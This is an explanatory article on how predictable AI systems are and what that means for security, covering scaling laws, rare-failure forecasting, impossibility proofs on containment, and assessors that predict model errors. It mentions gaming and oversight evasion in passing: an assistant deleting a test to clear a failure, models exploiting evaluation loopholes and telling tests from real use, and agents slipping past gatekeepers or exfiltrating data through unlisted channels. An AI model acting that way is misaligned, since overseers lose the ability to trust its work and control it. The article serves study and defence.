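# How predictable complex AI systems are, and what that means for securing them

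## What it means to predict an AI system, and why attackers change the question

Predictability, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), is how well people can anticipate a stated property of a system's behaviour before the behaviour occurs. The same system can be predictable in one property and unpredictable in another. A developer may know to within a percentage point how often a chatbot will answer school mathematics questions correctly, but have no idea what it will write to a particular user tomorrow. This difference matters to people who defend computer systems, because every defence relies on some assumption about how the software it protects, or protects against, will behave.

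### Trained models and the systems around them

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so if a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, somebody can find the line responsible and change it. A trained model has no such line. Its developers choose a structure, usually a neural network (a very large web of simple arithmetic operations). An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that govern those operations, until its output on a huge body of examples comes close to what the developers want. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Its developers can inspect every one, but they can't read them as a list of rules, so they find out what the model does mostly by running it. Running it once may not be enough, because chat software usually picks each word at random, using probabilities that the model supplies, and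 the same question can get different answers.

The model is also only one part of an AI system, which includes tools, instructions, surrounding software, hardware and human operators. The same model can be used in a chat window, where it can only produce text, or connected to software that lets it run commands on a company's servers. A forecast about the model alone is of limited use for predicting what happens on those servers.

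A narrow system is software for one bounded task, such as sorting customer complaints into departments. Its specification is that each complaint goes to the department where it belongs, so a tester can count the mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou, Casares and colleagues, 2026) points out that a general-purpose model has no single task to test against and so no specification to verify.

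An AI product can do more than its seller intends. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, so a product built for one purpose carried the whole range of the model's abilities. Those abilities are also uneven, or "jagged" as Bengio and colleagues call them. Leading systems answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in a picture. Success on a hard problem is therefore weaker evidence of success on an easy one than it would be for a human expert.

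### Four things one might predict

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), defines predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question "What will an AI system do?" A correct outcome can be as unpredictable as an error if no one could have foreseen it when the system was deployed. The report gives particular weight to outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted. For example, if a programmer tells an AI assistant to get rid of a test failure, the assistant might delete the test. This satisfies the instruction and no component has malfunctioned, but the programmer did not expect it.

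Zhou and colleagues have the more modest aim of predicting "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance or safety. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, needs to foresee only whether the car will arrive safely, not each turn of the wheel. A system can be predictable in this sense and still perform badly. If a complaint sorter always picks a wrong department, its accuracy is zero, but anyone can predict perfectly whether its next answer will be right.

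Either definition can apply at several levels, and much of the disagreement about AI and predictability comes from people talking about different ones. There are at least four:

- a single output, that is, what the system will do with this input on this occasion;
- a failure rate over a large batch of ordinary inputs;
- the abilities of the next model, which nobody has trained yet;
- the outcome of many systems acting together, and with the people who use them.

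An earlier version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), makes similar distinctions between predictions about one instance and a batch, one system and many, the near and distant future, and existing and hypothetical systems.

Being able to predict how often an AI system fails does not make its individual failures predictable. Suppose a software firm tries a coding assistant on 2,000 past programming tasks and finds that 95% of its changes work. The firm can then estimate a failure rate of 5% on similar work, give or take about one percentage point. But it cannot predict whether the assistant's change to the billing code this afternoon will work unless it also knows which kinds of task the assistant fails on. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars that all score 62.5% on average. One car's results depend almost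 entirely on how winding the road is, so its passengers can tell beforehand whether to get in. Two others show no simple pattern related to winding roads or fog, so their passengers can rely on little more than the average.

Being able to predict single outputs also doesn't guarantee being able to predict the failure rate. An engineer may know that the assistant always gets renaming right and always gets date calculations wrong. She can then predict single outputs very well, but she can't predict next month's failure rate until she knows how much of the work her colleagues give it will involve date calculations.

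Developers rely on scaling laws to predict the next model's average error. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates this error to the model's size, its data or the computing power ("compute") used to train it. The error, called the loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The curve is a power law, in the simplest case L = a·C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. Ganguli and colleagues report that such curves fit remarkably well across several orders of magnitude, provided developers increase size, data and training together; a shortage of any one of them limits the gain. A company can therefore estimate the loss a training run will achieve before paying for it.

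What the company gets from the curve is an average, though, and the firm that uses the coding assistant wants to know about particular skills. Ganguli and colleagues cite a family of program-writing models from Google in which the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as model size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters. Over the previous two orders of magnitude it had hardly moved. They compare the loss to a seasonal average and the particular skill to the daily weather, which can vary far more than the average does. (How often abilities really do appear abruptly, or "emerge", is a matter of dispute.)

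The last level is the hardest to infer from the others. Suppose the firm runs twenty copies of the assistant, each working on one part of a product that needs all twenty parts to work. If each part has a 95% success rate and failures are independent, the product works 0.95^20, or about 36%, of the time. But copies of one model may well make the same mistake on the same day. The product would work 95% of the time if the copies always failed together, and never if exactly one failed each day. A 95% success rate for each part is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0 to 95% for the product. These calculations also leave out the effects of copies reading and approving each other's work.

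### Why security asks for more than reliability

Reliability engineers plan for accidents, such as a disk wearing out or a user mistyping, while security engineers have to plan for somebody who wants the failure to happen. This can reverse a design decision. An engineer who thinks only of accidents will have an electronic door lock open during a power cut so that people can get out, but a burglar who can reach the power cable could then open the door by cutting it.

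If a failure occurs in one query per million, a developer should expect about 1,000 failures over a billion ordinary queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) observes that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing this failure entirely. If the failure is a garbled recipe, the developer can probably tolerate a thousand of them.

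An attacker changes the calculation because the one-in-a-million figure doesn't specify how the failures are spread across queries. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that an output sampled from that query shows the behaviour in question. Two models can have the same failure rate but different elicitation probabilities. In an "even" model, every query has an elicitation probability of one in a million. In a "spiked" model, one query in a million fails every time and the rest never fail. Ordinary users of either model will run into about 1,000 failures per billion queries, so nobody could use that count to tell the models apart.

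An attacker gains nothing from clever wording against the even model, and needs about 690,000 queries for a 50% chance of causing even one failure. Against the spiked model, the attacker needs to find only one bad query, which can then be reused to cause the failure every time and shared with others. Real models presumably lie somewhere in between, but Jones and colleagues find that risk is often concentrated in the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, which is evidence against the even model.

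This is the difference between the average case and the worst case. An average-case measure weights each input by how often ordinary users send it, while a worst-case measure depends only on the most damaging input anyone could send, however rare it is in normal use. Jones and colleagues define one measure of each kind. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour. With one output per query, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is a query's elicitation probability. Worst-query risk is the largest p among the n queries. For a million ordinary queries, the aggregate risk is about 63% for both the even and the spiked model. The worst-query risk is one in a million for the even model, but 1 for the spiked model if the million queries include a bad one.

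Even the worst-query figure can make a system look safer than it is, because it is a maximum over queries from some fixed source. In their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues consider only non-adaptive adversaries, who do not revise their queries in response to the replies. A serious attacker learns from each reply and may reach inputs that no sample of ordinary traffic would contain.

An AI system can also search for weak spots itself, without a human attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in their evaluations and to distinguish tests from real use. A system that tries many ways to reach its goal may get through a gap in the defences even if nobody intended an attack.

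For these reasons, defenders look for guarantees rather than failure rates. Google's handbook on secure and reliable systems defines a system invariant as a property that is always true, no matter how the system's environment behaves or misbehaves. A security invariant is one that a defence relies on, such as "only authorised users can read this database" or "this process cannot reach the internet". If the system permits even one behaviour that violates the property, the property is not an invariant and the system has a vulnerability. The spiked model and the even model both fail this test.

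Establishing an invariant takes a lot of work. According to Google, running a few tests and reading parts of the code does not give a high degree of confidence, and engineers who picture a system from its normal operation may misjudge how it behaves under attack or overload. Mathematical proof gives much more confidence, but one of the largest such projects, on a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took about 20 person-years. For a general-purpose model, nobody has a specification that defines what to prove. Defenders therefore try to enforce the invariant in the conventional software around the model. For example, network settings can block the coding assistant from reaching the internet, and that block should hold whatever the model produces.

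### The questions in dispute

How far this strategy can go depends on three questions on which researchers and engineers disagree. The first is whether behaviour becomes harder to anticipate as systems grow. The second is whether the failures of general-purpose systems differ in kind from ordinary software failures, or whether existing security practice already covers them. The third is whether defenders can count on the hardware and software that enforce their invariants to stay the same while AI systems improve faster than people normally revise tests, rules and defences.

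The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in an essay on HackerNoon, argues that observers cannot predict in detail what a system more intelligent than they are will do, even when they can predict the outcome. Zhou and colleagues hold that developers can forecast where a system will work safely without predicting those details, for instance with an assessor, a separate model that estimates beforehand whether an answer will be valid. Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, treats AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems, in which surprises come from interactions among many parts and can't be found by examining each part alone.

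## The case that a more capable system cannot be predicted in detail

The idea behind Yampolskiy's position comes partly from science fiction. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. According to a recollection reproduced in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected it and told Vinge that nobody else could write such a story either. An author can say that a character is a genius, but to describe the genius's plan, the author has to think of it. Vinge expected anyone trying to foresee a world with minds greater than ours to have the same problem.

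*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, states the claim more exactly. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If its programmers could have predicted its every move, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves by playing those moves. They were much weaker players than Kasparov, so they must have given up the ability to foresee Deep Blue's moves when they built it.

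### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof about superintelligence. He claims that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the specific actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. The proof has five steps:

1. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that some person can accurately predict its decisions.
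3. That person can then make the same decisions.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
5. Some person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts step 1, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

Step 3 is plausible as long as the prediction arrives before the decision is due. Step 4 is more doubtful. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry on Vinge's Principle points out that a person who knew nothing about chess could, in theory, predict every one of Deep Blue's moves by working through all its computations on paper. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, so at one position a minute it would take about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The example still shows that step 4 needs a limit on time and tools. Arbital's version has one, since it concerns prediction "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's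 does not, and *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a later survey that he co-wrote, notes that the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence.

The limit matters because people who want to predict an AI system can use computers. A developer can run a second copy of a model on the same input with the same random numbers and get the same output. She still can't predict next week's outputs because she doesn't know the inputs, which has nothing to do with her intelligence.

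Even if we grant step 4, the proof refutes only the supposition that somebody predicts every decision correctly. It therefore shows that everybody will get at least one decision wrong, but not how many. A beginner can predict some decisions, such as Deep Blue's move when its king is in check and only one legal move is left.

It also doesn't rule out setting limits on the decisions or ranking them. I can be certain that a correctly written chess program will not move a bishop like a knight. A decent club player might also rank the legal moves well enough that the program's choice is usually among her top five. Neither prediction makes anyone as good as the program, because knowing that the best move is one of five doesn't tell you which one to play. Step 4 therefore doesn't apply to these predictions.

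Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He writes that unpredictability still allows better-than-random statistical analysis but limits how well it can do, especially for superintelligent systems in novel domains. Brcic and Yampolskiy also concede that the proof leaves room for imperfect but sufficiently precise predictions, and they ask how much predictability would be enough. But Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, so we can only strive for "Safer AI". That conclusion assumes that guaranteeing safety requires predicting every action. The chess bishop is a very small counterexample, because we can guarantee that it stays on squares of one color without predicting its moves.

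In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy grants that programmers can fully verify a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe. But he argues that what matters is the worst case, which he takes to be a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. The paper also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who did much to develop Vinge's idea. Yudkowsky warns that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and that a single counterexample would refute it.

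### Predicting the win without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers did know in advance that it would try to win. As a program gets better, an observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

A spectator can know more about how a game will end than about the moves that lead there. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the spectator gives every legal move a probability. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, she can give each 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

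When RandomBlue plays a move that she thought very unlikely, she concludes that it has blundered, but when Deep Blue does, she concludes that it has found something she missed, and she lowers her estimate of its opponent's chances. She bases her forecast of the result on the fact that Deep Blue searches for moves that lead to a win, and her move probabilities leave that fact out.

Arbital explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. Yampolskiy quotes at length two philosophical objections to Vinge that go further. Nick Bostrom doubts that the future after superintelligence would be unpredictable. He expects a superintelligence to colonise space in a sphere that expands at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences compete, he expects economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggests that a superintelligence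 would be good at getting what it values, so one could forecast the state of the world it will bring about by working out which values its creators are likely to hold. There may be only a fairly small number of plausible candidates. Michael Nielsen, more modestly, accepts that predictions may become much less reliable but thinks that people can at least exclude some possibilities, such as those that would break the laws of physics.

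These are good objections to Vinge, who described science-fiction writers running into an "opaque wall across the future". They don't affect Yampolskiy's proof, because neither Bostrom nor Nielsen claims to predict a specific action. How much they help in practice depends on how well people know the system's goal. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its criterion for a good position, and the rules of chess define a win. Nobody writes the goals of a trained model in this way, and Yampolskiy adds that for most real-world tasks people know even the intended goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better. He also thinks that most of the many routes to any goal have side effects nobody wants. The route hardly matters in chess, because no sequence of legal moves can hurt anyone. But if a coding assistant has access to a company's servers, predicting that it will get the tests to pass leaves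 out most of what the company would like to know.

Yampolskiy's evidence from existing systems also comes from games. The developers of Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero could predict that their systems would try to win, but not what they would do on a given turn. He also proposes a heuristic, without measurements to support it, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the system.

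### Limits from the theory of computation

The arguments so far compare the predictor's ability with the system's, so they would not apply to a sufficiently clever predictor. Results from the theory of computation apply to any predictor that follows a procedure, however clever it is. The oldest concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no procedure can solve this for all programs and inputs.

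Suppose a procedure D could always determine correctly whether a given program would stop on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of any program and uses D to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If D's output is "stops", G runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own text, D's output about G is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

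For every checking procedure there is some program on which it fails, but there is no single program on which every procedure fails. Any given program either stops or runs forever, so a "checker" that always answers "stops" or one that always answers "runs forever" is right about it, although we may not know which.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to almost any question about what it computes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) uses a version of Rice's theorem in which no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is semantic if any two programs that always give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. "Never outputs a password" is semantic,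 while "is shorter than 100 lines" is not.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. It takes a program q that has the property and assumes that a program that never produces output lacks it. (If that program has the property, the proof uses a q that lacks it instead.) To find out whether a program p stops, the proof builds a new program that first runs p and then, if p finishes, behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when p stops, so a procedure that could always detect the property would solve the halting problem.

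Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same construction to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could decide, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm humans. They define a program HaltHarm that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out a harmful action. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine's program must be able to simulate any program and that its input includes the state of the world.

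In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER also rejects the added assumption, since engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

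I think the reply is right about programs designed to be checkable, but a program isn't checkable just because it is a particular one. Franco and Gershenson consider AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs on a computer. They describe a very simple agent that runs a program p on whatever input it receives and then, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program. If p can run any other program, no procedure can decide for every input whether this one, fixed agent will be unsafe. A single pass through a language model doesn't have this problem because it is a bounded computation, but the problem appears once the model can use external memory and run code, as many current agents can.

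Matthew Fox (2024) objects on different grounds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. He argues that containment is not a semantic property, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Two programs may give identical outputs even though one writes a secret into memory while running and later erases it, and anyone who can watch the memory can read the secret. The HaltHarm construction doesn't use Rice's theorem, but it assumes that running T is harmless in itself, which might not be true under Fox's definition. His objection shows a gap in a proof but gives no method for checking containment, and he expects that containment will turn out to be undecidable.

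A question that is undecidable in general can have a complete answer for a specific finite class of programs, but even a tiny class can take considerable work. One example is the busy beaver problem, which is about Turing machines, simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. The task is to find out which machines with a given number of internal states eventually stop when they start on a blank tape. Alfonseca and colleagues used the problem to illustrate how hard containment would be in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of their paper. At the time, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. *Turing machines deciders, part I*, by Blanchard, Deka and colleagues (2025), reports that a collaboration settled the five-state case in July 2024 after two years of work, by deciding all 181,385,789 machines that mattered. *Determination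 of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes the resulting list, which gives each machine's halting status and the method that established it. Adding one more state makes the problem far harder. By 2016, somebody had already found a six-state machine that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops.

Some of the programs in this project, known as deciders, could answer "halt", "does not halt" or "unknown". Allowing the third answer avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker that is always right and always reaches a verdict. A gatekeeper who runs only the programs that a sound checker has approved will never run a bad one, but she will turn away some good ones.

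Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that for a rule such as "never perform this forbidden operation", a gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no checkable set of rules will certify every safe program. One of his examples is a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the 18th century.

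Real computers have limited time and memory, so these questions are decidable in principle, but they can still be hard. Pérez-Acle proves that if the rule covers only a program's first T steps, any checker that is always correct must take essentially T steps on some programs, so it saves nothing over running them. Franco and Gershenson show that deciding whether an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete when its context, values and running time are bounded. This puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them.

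These are all worst-case results, however. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Most of the hard cases are programs that someone constructed to be hard, such as one that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an attacker or a capable system that writes its own code and has a reason to get past the gatekeeper.

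Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession. In the 2016 version, they note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none of them will start a nuclear war. They doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. In the 2021 version, they allow for approximate solutions with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

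The theorems do not settle whether a restricted system could still be useful. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems only from operations that have been proven aligned, and requiring that the systems always stop. Alfonseca and colleagues reply to such proposals that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be restricted in this way. CSER answers that the problems people care about are not arbitrary either.

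Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is irreducible if the only way to find out its later states is to run every step that leads to them. Only some programs are irreducible, so one has to show it case by case, whereas Rice's theorem covers a whole class of questions. A program that starts at zero and adds two at every step, for example, can be predicted without running it, because anyone can work out that it will reach two million after a million steps. Even when a program is irreducible, a developer can still learn what it does by running it somewhere safe.

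A process that is irreducible in detail can still be predictable at a larger scale. Yampolskiy quotes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to the states of their neighbours. Israeli and Goldenfeld used coarse-graining, which replaces each block of cells with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that governs these larger cells. The new rule works if coarse-graining the grid and then applying the rule gives the same result as running the original automaton and then coarse-graining. They found that some irreducible processes become predictable, and even reducible, at this coarser level. Similarly, people can predict the temperature of a room without tracking its molecules.

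A coarse description of a system is useful for security only if it keeps the details that matter. Average temperature is a useful description of a room because no single molecule affects it much, but a server's security can depend on a single file permission.

### Strategies that nobody can list in advance

If Vinge's argument holds, *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes its main consequence for defenders. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds and can't make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do there. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, since the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

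How predictable a system is depends on the domain as well as on the agent. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich if it has too many possible strategies for us to search for the best ones, and if our knowledge of how it works doesn't let us easily rule possibilities out. The entry's examples range from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game up to the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe on a physical computer is richer than chess or Go as logical games, because the computer is a physical object that affects its surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that switches its transistors to form a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent.

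Yudkowsky points out that even a system less competent than a human may surprise people if it searches a part of the search space that they find hard to handle. He thinks most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things are of this type. Defenders therefore can't assume that surprises will begin only when somebody builds a superintelligence.

In the strong form of this claim, we wouldn't recognise a good strategy even if we saw it. Yudkowsky's example is an 11th-century householder who wants to cool his home. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls but not a drawing of an air conditioner, because he lacks the physics that explains why it works. Similarly, a security team that reviews an agent's plans before approving them might see nothing wrong with a plan that breaks the team's defences.

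How likely this is remains open. The LessWrong entry *strong uncontainability* gives arguments for and against it. One argument for it is that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have often been surprised by newly discovered ways to exploit it. One argument against it is that some domains seem to be well understood. For example, chemists have good reason to believe that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The entry does not settle whether, under the best conditions, anyone could be closer to 20% or 80% confident of having contained an AI in an isolated computer with no rich channels to the outside.

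Unpredictability first weakens defences that consist of a list of known attacks. If a firm blocks the five ways its staff can imagine a coding assistant sending data out of the company, it is protected against only those five. Blocking the network altogether also covers ways nobody has thought of, but the firm then has to identify every connection that exists. An agent that finds one the firm missed, such as a shared printer or an employee who copies its output into an email, can use it. The firm therefore still needs a complete list, but a list of connections is much shorter than a list of attacks, and the firm installed most of the items on it.

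## The case that behaviour can be predicted at the level that matters

Zhou and colleagues think that users seldom need to predict what a system will do, which is the subject of Vinge's argument. Someone who asks a chatbot for a marketing speech wants wording that she wouldn't have thought of herself, but she would like to know beforehand whether the speech will follow her outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade people to buy the product. These are validity indicators, as are a system's response time and energy consumption.

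Zhou and colleagues propose a research field, Predictable AI, to forecast such indicators. They aim to find the conditions under which a system will predictably work, which they call its validity envelope. This aim falls between verifying a general-purpose system for every input, which they accept nobody can do, and reporting an average score, which they consider too coarse to act on. All else being equal, they would choose the more predictable of two systems, and they want developers to put predictability ahead of performance.

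### When the less accurate system is safer

Suppose a software firm tries two coding assistants on the same 2,000 past tasks. Assistant A gets 95% of them right, and nobody can find a pattern in its 100 failures. Assistant B gets 90% right, failing on 190 of the 300 tasks that involve date calculations but only 10 of the other 1,700.

The firm's programmers have time to do 300 of the tasks themselves. If the firm uses B, they do the date calculations, and B makes 10 mistakes on the rest, a failure rate of about 0.6%. If the firm uses A, they can only pick 300 tasks at random. This avoids about 15 of A's mistakes and leaves 85, so the failure rate is still 5%. Although A is the more accurate assistant, using it leaves the firm with more than eight times as many mistakes as using B.

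B is safer only because the programmers help. Without them, B would make twice as many mistakes as A. The programmers also spend time on 110 date calculations that B would have got right, and the firm has to recognise a date calculation before B attempts it.

### A definition of predictability

Zhou and colleagues define predictability using an "AI ecosystem", which consists of the task instances, AI systems and users at a given time, and a record of which user gives which task to which system. Each combination produces an output with a validity v, which might be 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. The history H contains the ecosystems up to the present and all earlier outputs with their validity. A predictor takes H and gives a probability for each possible value of v, either now or at a later time.

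Someone can know that an assistant will fix a bug without knowing how to fix it. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't apply to this kind of prediction, because the predictor doesn't have to work out the output.

The unpredictability Q of the ecosystem is the error of the best available predictor. With the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, this is

Q = min E[(p − v)²],

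where p is the predicted probability of success, E is the average over cases, and the minimum is over all the predictors that somebody with a given budget of data and computing power could build. For assistant A, nobody can do better than to predict 95% every time, which gives Q = 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.048. For assistant B, the same approach would give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But a predictor that checks for date calculations can predict 37% for those tasks and 99.4% for the others, which brings the error down to about 0.040. B is therefore more predictable than A.

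Q depends on the available predictors, so a failed attempt to forecast a system's errors gives only an upper bound on its unpredictability, since someone with better data might find a pattern. Some randomness will defeat any predictor, though. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast still has a Brier score of 0.21. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable and has a Q of zero, so Zhou and colleagues recommend weighing Q against expected validity rather than minimising Q alone.

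### How an assessor works

An assessor does this forecasting for individual tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment with four versions of GPT-3 on data wrangling, the chore of converting text, forms and spreadsheets into a consistent format. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the system on many tasks and record which answers are right.
2. Describe each task by features that are known before the system answers. In this case, they included properties of the input, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the size of the model.
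3. Train a predictor to estimate the chance of success from these features. The experimenters used a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees.
4. Choose a threshold. They chose 1%.
5. When a new task arrives, compute the estimate and refuse the task if it falls below the threshold. Alternatively, pass the task to a person or a better system.

A threshold of 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the remaining ones. Nearly a third of the accepted answers were still wrong, because this threshold removes only the almost hopeless cases. A higher threshold would remove more failures but also more correct answers.

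The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If the software firm pays £1,000 to repair a bad change and £50 to have a programmer do the task instead, it should use the assistant only when p, the estimated chance of success, is above 95%. Above that level, the expected repair cost, (1 − p) × £1,000, is less than £50. This works only if the assessor is calibrated, so that about 95% of the tasks with an estimate of 95% succeed.

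The firm could also use the assistant's own estimate of its confidence. In the GPT-3 experiment, the models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than the assessor did. For the largest version, the Brier score was 0.096, against 0.125 for the assessor. But the firm has to run the model to get this estimate, which wastes money on tasks that will fail. Zhou and colleagues add that training on human preferences has made such estimates much less reliable in some models.

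### Can users tell which tasks are safe?

Many users have no assessor and rely on their own sense of what is easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested whether this works. They examined 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Some were "raw" models, and others had received further training to follow instructions or give acceptable answers. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. For each task, the researchers estimated how likely people thought an average person was to fail, on a scale from 0 to 100.

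People's sense of difficulty was informative, since all the models got fewer answers right as the tasks got harder. But there was almost no level of difficulty, however low, at which a user could count on a correct answer. A model might add numbers of 50 digits or more and then fail to "Add 3913 and 92". No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level of any benchmark, after allowing for guessing in the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. The one exception was science, where it was almost perfect on everything up to medium difficulty.

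The later models also declined to answer much less often. Raw models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, while models with further training tended to give plausible wrong answers. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers. The checkers reliably caught errors only in easy additions and a somewhat wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. On other questions, they accepted many wrong answers even when they could see that the question was hard.

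The researchers suggest that this trend arose because developers rewarded high benchmark scores and penalised answers that looked uncertain, and that different training could reverse it. They did not test models that use external tools or elaborate reasoning, which have since become common. The study is therefore good evidence about models up to 2023, but it does not show how reliable current models are on easy tasks.

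### How well assessors predict errors

People are bad at predicting how language models will perform. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which participants predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than random guessing. The paper's benchmark tests whether software can make better predictions.

PredictaBoard is a benchmark that scores pairs, each consisting of a language model and an assessor that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly. The assessor may not use the model's answers, partly to stop the model from manipulating it. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained simple assessors on the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They used four ways of converting each question's text into numbers and three types of predictor, so each model had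 12 assessors, making 492 pairs in total.

The main metric comes from an accuracy-rejection curve. As the threshold rises, the assessor rejects more questions and the model's accuracy on the remaining ones should improve. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, and the score is the largest share of questions the model-assessor pair can accept without exceeding it. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this the predictably valid region. At a 5% tolerance, assistant A in the example above could accept every task and assistant B only 85% of them. At 1%, A could accept none, while B could still accept 85%. The ranking of real pairs also changed with the tolerance.

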